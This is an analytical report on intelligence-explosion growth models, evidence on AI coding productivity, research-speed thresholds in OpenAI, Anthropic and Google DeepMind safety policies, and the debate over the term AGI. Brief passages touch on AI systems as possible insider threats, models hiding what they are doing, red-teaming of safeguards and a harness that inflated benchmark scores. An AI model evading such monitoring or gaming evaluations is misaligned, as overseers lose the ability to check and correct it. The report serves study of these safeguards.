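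The usual models make the yearly increase in AI technology, A, proportional to a power of A. Growth in these models is super-exponential only if the power is above 1, and any power above 1 makes A infinite by a definite date. That result depends on the choice of formula. If the yearly increase is instead proportional to A × log(A), the growth rate still rises forever, but A is finite on every date.

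Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. But a forecaster might take seriously the date at which a model's growth becomes infinite, and such a model puts an enormous amount of progress in the last months before that date.

Those models also let every improvement speed up research immediately, but in practice a new AI model can't help until someone has trained it. Ord calls the time needed for one round of the loop the generation time, as in a chain reaction, and shows that growth can't be singular unless this time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

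If every round of improvement takes the same amount of time, an AI's capability stays finite at any given date, however large the gains per round. Suppose its capability starts at 2 and is squared every six months. It goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and passes 4 billion after two and a half years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but only a limited number of rounds fit in before any given date, and each one produces a finite result.

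Suppose instead that each round only doubles capability. If every round takes six months, capability quadruples each year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the first round takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the rounds last 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, and so on. Any number of these rounds fits into 12 months, so capability would pass every finite level within a year.

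In reality the rounds would stop shrinking somewhere. The next table shows what happens if they halve in length until they reach a minimum.

| Shortest possible round | Growth in the first year | Growth in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (no shortening) | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| 3 months | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 16-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 1 week | 64-fold | about 4.5 quadrillion-fold |

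The minimum round length makes a moderate difference in the first year and a very large one in the second. Once rounds shrink to that length, growth is exponential again at a much faster rate, so R is back to exactly 1. Someone who watched the rounds get shorter would know that progress was accelerating, but not how fast it would end up. If capability here means effective compute, growth with one-week rounds would reach another limit anyway, because software would use up all 12 of Forethought's orders of magnitude about eight months into the second year.

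Ord thinks a likely course for a real explosion is that AI first shortens the generation time towards machine speed, then progress continues at a fast exponential rate, and finally it levels off as the AI approaches some ceiling, as it does in Burtsev's model.

Nobody knows the minimum time for one loop of AI research. Ord's examples range from seconds for an AI to rewrite the instructions and tools around a model, to months to develop a better way of training one, to decades to develop a successor to the machines that print today's chips. The quickest loops probably run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays the same. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related limit, that adding researchers helps less if they can't all work at once. An experiment that depends on an earlier result has to wait for it, however many AIs are available.

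Rounds take even longer outside AI companies, as in Narayanan's example of clinical trials. A software explosion could therefore start and level off before the first chip factory built in response opens.

### Paying for more research

AI and the wider economy can also affect each other through money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the technological feedback loop, advances in one sector make research in others more productive, as when better software helps chip designers and better chips help software researchers. In the economic feedback loop, automation raises output and some of the extra income pays for more research.

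Their condition for explosive growth is that the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns to research. Neither loop has to outweigh them alone, so a forecaster who measured only the software loop could wrongly conclude that growth would not accelerate.

In one simulation, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes singular within six years. If that were right, it would strongly support the growth milestone, because AI that could do only 5% of the work elsewhere would be far from general.

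There are reasons to doubt the six-year figure, though. Ord uses this work as an example of the standard approach, in which improvements feed back continuously, so his objection about generation times applies. Davidson and colleagues call the simulation simple and calibrate it to recent trends in AI progress. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation advances quickly enough, as Tadepalli also found for AI research alone. No one has settled whether the combined condition holds today. Cunningham and colleagues, whose model has a similar economic loop, list estimating it as future work.

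Research and automation seem to depend on each other in these models. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) describes a loop between production and research, and concludes that automating production can't sustain growth in the long run without a matching effort at innovation. At a more basic level, the economic loop also requires customers to get enough out of AI to keep paying for it.

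### How far the gains have travelled

Software development is the best place to look for evidence, since programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared their subsequent output.

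The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task on their own. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| What the developer produced | Amount compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
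| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort of 0.25, which means much more code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers.

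Even less reached users. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, though hardly at all in one marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, hasn't risen in any of them, and a larger share of new apps find almost no audience. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

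Businesses report a similar gap. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June. Among companies with over $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Yet 37% of all respondents credited AI with some effect on their company's operating profit, about the same share as the year before.

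However, profit is a poor measure of what AI contributes. If AI lets every bakery in a town cut its costs by 10%, competition may push down the price of bread until the bakeries earn what they did before, and the customers get the benefit. The 37% also counts respondents who reported any effect at all, so it would not change if the effect at one of their companies tripled. But the share reporting a large effect, at least 5% of profit, was also flat, at about 6%.

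Eighty percent of the respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but people are bad at judging this. Quartz (2026) describes a METR trial in which developers using AI thought they had finished 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. METR later found some sign of a speedup with newer tools, but didn't consider it reliable.

### What this implies about stronger AI

These findings suggest that faster coding does not necessarily mean faster economic growth. They are much weaker evidence about AI that could do the whole job, because the bottleneck in the GitHub study is people, and an AI that reviewed code as well as a senior engineer would remove part of it.

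Stronger tools haven't clearly removed it so far. Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. The gain in releases has therefore fallen from about a quarter of the gain in commits to a sixth. However, agents that work on their own became widely available only in mid-2025, and some of the code they wrote may not have shipped yet. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use. The McKinsey survey suggests there is a lot of it, since 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents.

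Better AI might not remove the limit on demand in the app stores. People have only so many hours a day to spend on apps, so a thousand excellent new ones would mostly take users from each other. This limit has more to do with apps than with AI. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would easily find users, although it would first have to pass clinical trials.

The low elasticity may also matter inside AI companies. Tadepalli's headline estimate of capability returns indicates whether tasks that only humans can do would hold research back. If the elasticity for AI research were 0.25 instead of the 0.61 he assumed, that estimate would fall from 3.45 to about 1.8, which is still above the threshold of 1 but by a much smaller margin. Shipping an app differs from training a model, so the 0.25 figure is only weak evidence about AI research.

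### If the loop produces general systems

People who favour the growth milestone can accept this evidence and still expect a transformation. In their view, the software loop only has to produce AI that can then speed up hospitals or factories. Eth and Davidson argue in their work for Forethought that the first systems able to automate AI development fully could create dramatically more advanced ones within months, without any extra computing power. If those successors were broadly capable, the companies that now wait for a human reviewer would have no reason to do so.

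The industrial loops might then speed up too. Forethought considers three scenarios fairly plausible:

- In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI finds much quicker ways to make chips and build factories, so the hardware loops take over before the software loop runs out.
- In the bumpy scenario, the software explosion slows after about a thousandfold improvement, and the hardware loops start slowly some time later.
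- In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology is enough to make progress accelerate. A full-stack explosion begins at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later.

The rapid and bumpy scenarios both begin when R passes 1 in software, but they differ in how far the software loop goes. Forethought estimates that a thousandfold gain in effective compute is about equal to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A software explosion equal to two such jumps might therefore transform industry within a few years, while one equal to a single jump might be followed by a long wait for factories.

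The reply also assumes that the successors would be general, which Ord disputes. Many of the models define A as computing efficiency, so they show an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in its intelligence. He adds that AI could also work on its own intelligence, so these models may understate what would happen. But even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI good at work that no program can score, so an explosion could end with a system that is still worse than people at some things.

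Plentiful, cheap AI labour could fix that only if the judgement AI picks up in research carries over to other work. If it does, reaching the growth threshold is an early warning of general AI, which is what changes the economy. If it doesn't, the loop could greatly improve software without easing the shortage of nurses.

General AI would still need time to build physical things. Forethought cites the fruit fly, whose numbers can double within days, as proof that nature can copy a small computer very quickly, though it concedes that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs as a chip can. Ord expects every loop to have a minimum duration, however intelligent the AI. Chip factories offer a practical test because they now take years to build. If AI cut that to a few months, the acceleration would have spread from AI labs to physical industry.

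## Research-speed thresholds in company safety policies

Three AI companies already watch for acceleration in their own research and have set thresholds for it in their safety policies. In November 2026, Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met its threshold.

### What the policies define

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each use two kinds of condition. One is met when AI can do a particular researcher's job, so it is a level threshold, though much narrower than AGI. The other is met when progress reaches a particular rate. The table gives the conditions in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (took effect July 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

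| Condition | Kind | What AI must do | Compared with | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Job | Help as much as if every OpenAI researcher had a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Job | Work as a superhuman research scientist | Human scientists | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Rate | Produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Several months" |
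| Anthropic | Job | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Anthropic's own staff | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Rate | Double the pace at which overall AI capabilities improve | Progress without significant help from AI | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Job | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The human team | Not stated |
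| Google DeepMind | Rate | Speed up AI progress substantially | Historical rates | Not stated |

OpenAI describes its Critical level as recursive self-improvement, or fully automated AI research, and meeting either of its two conditions is enough. Its example of a new generation is the step from o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks, which implies that such a step took about 20 weeks in 2024. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, nobody can measure this speedup because OpenAI doesn't define a generation, explain how to compare one with another, or specify how long "several months" is.

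If a model reaches High, OpenAI won't release it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends those safeguards.

To meet Anthropic's rate condition, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic can count either an expected or an observed doubling.

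Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two such years into one, which is an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years' progress in one. Anthropic notes that doubling its researchers' productivity isn't the same thing, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

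Google DeepMind gives no number, so its staff must decide when an acceleration is "substantial". Both of its conditions are "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes measures such as tighter security and limits on deployment. A later version, 3.1, adds earlier warning levels for some risks, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. But Google DeepMind applies the warning level in its machine-learning research chapter to stealth and situational awareness (a model's ability to hide what it is doing and to understand its own circumstances) rather than to research speed.

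All three companies decide for themselves whether they have met a condition. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" have the final say on the risk reports, which cover whether the company has crossed its thresholds. They then share each report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

When Anthropic meets its threshold, it plans to do four main things:

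- complete ambitious research projects on security
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from insiders, including the AI systems themselves
- systematically test how its models behave
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.

Anthropic's current safety policy doesn't promise to slow down, though an earlier version included a commitment to pause (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The current version contains stricter recommendations, such as protecting models from even the best-resourced state attackers, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unless other companies do too.

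### Anthropic's threshold in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold was compressing two years of AI progress from the 2018–2024 period into one. Readers couldn't tell whether "progress" meant AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, so Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant capabilities. It had already admitted in February, when judging its model Claude Opus 4.6 against an older threshold, that such judgements were becoming more subjective than it would like.

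Anthropic's risk report that month concluded that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Besides the problems with the staff survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

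METR still agreed with the conclusion, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in an important field, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so since its release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounts for changes Anthropic was expected to make to its report, and adds that none of this applied to Claude Mythos Preview. So by the time outsiders had checked the claim about Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a stronger model that the claim didn't cover.

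In August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, an article in the newsletter Future Shock, that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

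The next estimate came in September, in the system card (a technical and safety report on a model) for Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate was a speedup of 1.5x or more, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That didn't rule out a doubling, but Anthropic still didn't designate any of its models as exceeding the threshold.

Its position changed within nine days in November:

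- On 2 November, Anthropic warned in a share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 5 November, METR published its finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that from her reading of the study and of Anthropic's policy, it looked as if the threshold "has already been crossed". Sam McCandlish said the analysis that Anthropic was promising would cover where the company stood against its policy, as ETV Bharat reports.
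- On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- On 10 November, in a new version of the filing, Anthropic stated that it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

Zinner points out that the last two statements don't contradict each other, because one is about a particular model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news article that cites Gizmodo, describes the same change between the two filings. Two days after the second filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the company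 said it was still "evaluating the implications".

Cotra and Anthropic therefore agree that the company has met the threshold, but Cotra relied on an acceleration that METR had measured, while Anthropic relied on what it expects. A company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose serious risks, so Anthropic may have been more cautious in the filing than in a press release.

It isn't yet clear what the decision will change. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company had already completed one of the planned measures on 6 October. It built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards and compared it with the outsiders who had tested its biological weapons safeguards. It is harder to predict whether the decision will lead to a full outside review. Anthropic has to get one for a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that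 crosses the threshold, but it has declared the threshold met without naming any such model.

### Choosing the baseline

Whether progress has doubled depends on the comparison period. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year on some index during one long period, 6 points a year during the next, and now gain 14. Progress is now 2.3 times as fast as in the slower period but only 1.4 times as fast as in the faster one. Anthropic's policy requires comparison with the fastest extended period, which makes a false alarm less likely.

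Progress at Anthropic may have been unusually slow during METR's baseline period, which ended in October 2025. If an earlier run of three generations was faster, METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration overstates how close Anthropic is to its own threshold. But AI was already helping with research by 2025, so the rate without that help may have been lower than the rate METR measured, and the true acceleration could be larger.

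OpenAI avoids some of this trouble by naming a year. But a fixed year becomes less useful as models change, since nobody can say which improvement in 2026 matches the step from o1 to o3. Anthropic's comparison stays relevant for longer, but it requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, and nobody can observe that speed once every researcher uses AI.

A precise threshold is also awkward when the measurement is rough. Anthropic's public claim in August of less than 2 was literally true given METR's figure of 1.97, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, according to Brinsa.

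### Attributing the speedup to AI

Whether a given pace of progress crosses Anthropic's threshold can depend on its cause. Zinner reports that in August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but thought AI had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then. So a company could cross the threshold without speeding up, if AI's help replaced a temporary boost such as a research breakthrough.

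The threshold also depends on how much of the doubling AI must cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. That would not satisfy a rule requiring AI to double the pace by itself. Anthropic requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so the main uncertainty is whether progress is now twice as fast overall.

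In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes one reason to credit AI for the acceleration. A hiring spree, new data or a breakthrough might have started it, but none of them can explain why it has lasted. This is a reasonable argument against any single burst of progress as the explanation, but a weaker one against several bursts in a row or continued hiring. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that would help outsiders tell these explanations apart.

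### Secret evidence and late detection

Anthropic's latest decision is even harder for outsiders to check than its earlier ones, because it depends on forecasts. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't discuss because of the redactions. In the filing, Anthropic didn't say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. McCandlish, who defended the redactions, is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, so the same person helps decide both whether the company has crossed its threshold and what the public can know about it.

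*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes taking the decision away from the company. OpenAI would have to halt when an independent body found that its AI could complete half of the tasks that take people two months. An outside judge would remove the conflict of interest, but this test would be hard to run. Two months of work is more than 300 hours, while the longest METR task in Tadepalli's main calculation takes 18.5 hours. The proposal would also replace a growth threshold with a level threshold.

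Speedups also show up late in measurements, because a company has to do the research, train a model and test it before its scores can reflect a faster trend. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. If its July models did cross the threshold, as METR considers plausible, almost four months passed before Anthropic declared it met, which at twice the normal pace is nearly eight months' worth of progress.

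OpenAI's rate condition would take even longer to trigger, because the speedup has to last for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would make progress equal to 15 months at its 2024 pace before it met the condition. The job condition might give an earlier warning, though the essay on LessWrong argues that AI better than the best human researchers is also too late a signal.

Anthropic's use of forecasts is sensible because work on safety measures that take months to prepare has to start before the danger arrives. But it also makes mistakes harder to detect. If progress doesn't accelerate in 2027, the forecast may have been wrong, or Anthropic may have deliberately slowed down.

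### Fast progress without criticality

None of the three companies defines its threshold as a self-sustaining loop. Progress can meet every rate condition in the table while the reproduction number, R, is below 1, because such a loop can still multiply the pace if the company keeps adding staff and computers. In Anthropic's example, where computing power and algorithms contribute equally, if returns to research are 1, an R of two thirds would double the overall pace of progress, and an R of about 0.89 would make it five times as fast, which would meet OpenAI's Critical level if it lasted.

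Conversely, in Burtsev's a = 3 scenario, R passes 1 but progress barely speeds up, so none of these policies would require a company to do anything.

This may be the right choice for safety, since fast progress leaves less time to react whether or not the acceleration continues. But such a threshold is less useful for forecasting, because the pace alone doesn't show whether R is above 1.

Anthropic comes closest to testing whether the loop of AI improving AI sustains itself, because it requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. But a company could expect greater acceleration because it plans to run far more AI systems as researchers next year. To test for a self-sustaining loop, Anthropic would have to estimate whether progress would keep accelerating if its staff and computing power stopped growing.

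## Whether to retire the label AGI

METR and Anthropic could argue about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold because the company had written it down. People who argue about whether AGI has arrived usually have different thresholds in mind, and some researchers and company heads now want to drop the term.

### A word that worked from a distance

Helen Toner, who directs CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, makes the fullest argument for dropping the term. In a 2026 essay, she calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. People differ on whether it means AI that matches humans or exceeds them, and on whether the test is doing economically valuable work or learning new things as efficiently as a person does.

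A vague term can be useful when its target is far off, just as signs for "London" help a driver 300 miles away but not one already in the city looking for a particular street. In the early 2000s, when a typical AI system could read zip codes or detect credit card fraud but not both, "AGI" described something clearly different. Toner thinks today's best systems are within the range of things the term could mean, since they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

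AI's abilities are so uneven that there could be a long gap between meeting the first definition of AGI and meeting the last, which makes the differences between definitions matter more. Had its abilities all improved together, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp and then a person, AI might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Toner notes that serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

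She finds that people mostly use the term for two purposes. One is to predict that the world will change abruptly after some event, in which case she would rather they named the event. She suggests four:

- fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could lead to massive and irreversible job losses
- self-sufficient AI, the milestone Cotra prefers
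- AI that is conscious or has moral status for some other reason, which should change how people treat it.

Fully automated AI research is a more precise milestone than AI that is "as adaptable as humans", because we can check whether any people still work on the research. "As adaptable as humans" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or how much time to learn them, so it is nearly as vague as "AGI". Its advantage over "AGI" is that it is linked to a specific consequence, job losses, so we at least know what to ask people who are worried about it.

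The other purpose is to say that AI can still get much better. Toner accepts "superintelligence" for this. She considers that term fuzzy too, but thinks superintelligence is still far enough away to point in a direction. The term may not serve this purpose for long, since thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* already uses it for AI that can fully automate AI research, a far lower bar than the one Genewein and colleagues set.

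### What company leaders say about it

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company most closely associated with AGI, has criticised the term at least twice. In January 2025, he said it had "become a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He preferred OpenAI's five levels of progress, and said that some people would call each of those levels AGI. That August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", because different companies and people define it differently (Telecomlive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman gets a rethink on the AI term*).

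But Altman kept using the term. At the press briefing for GPT-5, also in August 2025, he said we would have AGI when AI could learn continuously. *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5*, an online essay, says its author had never heard him mention this missing ability before. Windows Central's *openai ceo sam altman claims agi might have already whooshed by* reports that on another occasion he said AGI might already have "whooshed by".

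Anthropic's leaders are more consistent. Fortune (2025) reports that Dario Amodei dislikes the term and talks about "powerful AI" instead, which he thought could arrive by 2027. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told CNBC that the idea of AGI may be "outdated" (Briefly, *Anthropic's president says the idea of AGI may already be outdated*). She gave a brief version of Toner's argument, saying that by some definitions AI has already surpassed people, for instance in writing code, yet Claude still can't do many things that people can.

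These leaders have an interest in whether the label is retired. The Enlightened Spectator writes in *Artificial General Intelligence* that the word AGI has anchored billions of dollars of fundraising. A company that has raised money to build AGI benefits if nobody can say exactly what it promised. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". OpenAI used the term when it launched its next flagship model.

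### The Astra dispute

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips trained the model, announced that AGI had arrived. In *Money for nothing*, Buck (2026) complains that most of those who declared the new era had something to sell, and that none of them defined it. Brockman was a little more careful elsewhere in the briefing, where he said he thought that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about the time of the launch, and perhaps to GPT-6 Astra itself (Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*).

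Much of the argument was about a single test, ARC-AGI-3. The AI has to solve unfamiliar puzzles that resemble simple video games, without being told the rules or the goal. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it released the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* noted that Huang had recently said AGI was already here, and he has said so again since the test's release.

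Astra's score depended on the harness, which is the software that connects the model to the puzzle and controls what it remembers between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for two:

- The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra's best score was 62.7%.
- The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 99.9%.

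The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* seems too harsh in treating the higher score as a product of the software. ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of harnesses, since people can build their own knowledge of a puzzle into them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that a handmade harness once got Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 97.1% on a puzzle the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. But ARC Prize's description of the Provider Adapter mentions only memory, not hints about the puzzles, and people who try the puzzles also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, because they can all use the same harness.

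Both figures depend on how efficiently the AI acts, so they are not percentages of human ability. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize divides the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players by the number the AI takes, then squares the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as that player scores 25%. One that solved every level with 26% more actions would score about 63%.

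ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra meaningful progress but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". He had said at the test's launch that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and ARC Prize notes that closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, came to a similar conclusion within hours of Astra's launch in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He found the result impressive but expected many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. He wanted to see Astra try ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on in 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them.

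OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so it requires different evidence. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of workplace tasks. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, which covers 44 occupations. Live Science reports that Astra ranked significantly lower on that version than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

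Brockman, Kamradt and Marcus could have agreed on every one of these scores and still disagreed about whether Astra was AGI. So a forecaster who has the scores learns nothing more from the answer. The scores were also open to dispute, since OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch, according to The Next Web.

### What the choice of milestone does to a forecast

The same problem affects dates. Several recent forecasts that people might loosely call AGI forecasts concern quite different events.

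Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, has forecasting questions about two versions of general AI. The weaker one must pass tests that include the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and a conversation in which it must seem human. The stronger one must get through a longer, more hostile conversation and also control a robot that can assemble a model car.

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts two narrower milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than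 on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| What has to happen | Who made the forecast, and when | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman AI researcher exists | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| A superhuman AI researcher exists | thezvi, November 2026 | Less than 50% in 2027 |
| An automated coder exists | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
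| AI passes the weaker set of tests | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| AI builds its successor with no human involvement | Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
| AI passes the stronger set of tests | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

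Three of these forecasts point to around 2028, but each is for a different milestone: an AI that passes some tests, one that replaces programmers, and one that builds its successor. Someone who read only that "AGI is expected in 2028" might think three independent sources agreed.

The definitions don't explain all of the differences between forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland are two years apart on the same milestone, and thezvi thinks the AI Futures Project is too confident about another milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a stricter definition and a different group of people, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from each. It also surveyed its panel months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

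A fixed definition lets readers see when people change their minds. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures team, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, after METR's assessment, the whole team thought one would probably arrive in 2027. If they had been forecasting "AGI", readers couldn't have known whether the team had changed its expectations or its definition.

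Critics can also say exactly what they dispute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the length of task that OpenAI's models can do 80% of the time in the company's actual research, and objects that it grew far more slowly from June to October than these forecasts imply. Both sides can track this measure, though the slower growth might still be compatible with METR's finding, since AI can speed up research without working alone for long.

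A clear definition can still be hard to check. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that nobody knows what length of task an automated coder would have to handle, or whether any finite length would be enough. They therefore added two other ways to estimate when it will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Both of the project's milestones also depend on whether a company would rather give up all its researchers or all its AI, a choice it will probably never face.

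The most alarming recent warnings show why listeners should ask for a definition. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes three of them. Kokotajlo forecasts an intelligence explosion in 2027, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, and Paul Christiano sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody will overthrow the government. These are different events, and what Christiano describes could happen without either of the others. thezvi makes the same point about timelines in general under the heading "Time Until What?"

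### What would be lost without the word

None of Toner's four alternatives simply means breadth, so people would still need a word for what a system lacked if it was brilliant at AI research and bad at almost everything else. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that "general" is the word that matters. Earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold each had one purpose, while language models turned out to have a vast number.

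Sloan concludes from this that AGI is already here. Toner similarly thinks the first ChatGPT was "general" in a meaningful way in 2022. If so, the label still distinguishes today's AI from a chess program, but it can't also name a future milestone.

A milestone that requires an AI to do everything may not be coherent. Gopnik says that no single kind of intelligence can do everything, because some abilities conflict. Young children's minds change fast, which helps them learn quickly and flexibly but makes them poor at long-term planning. She expects similar trade-offs in machines. An AI company might get around them by combining several systems with different strengths, but then people would have to decide whether the collection counts as one AGI.

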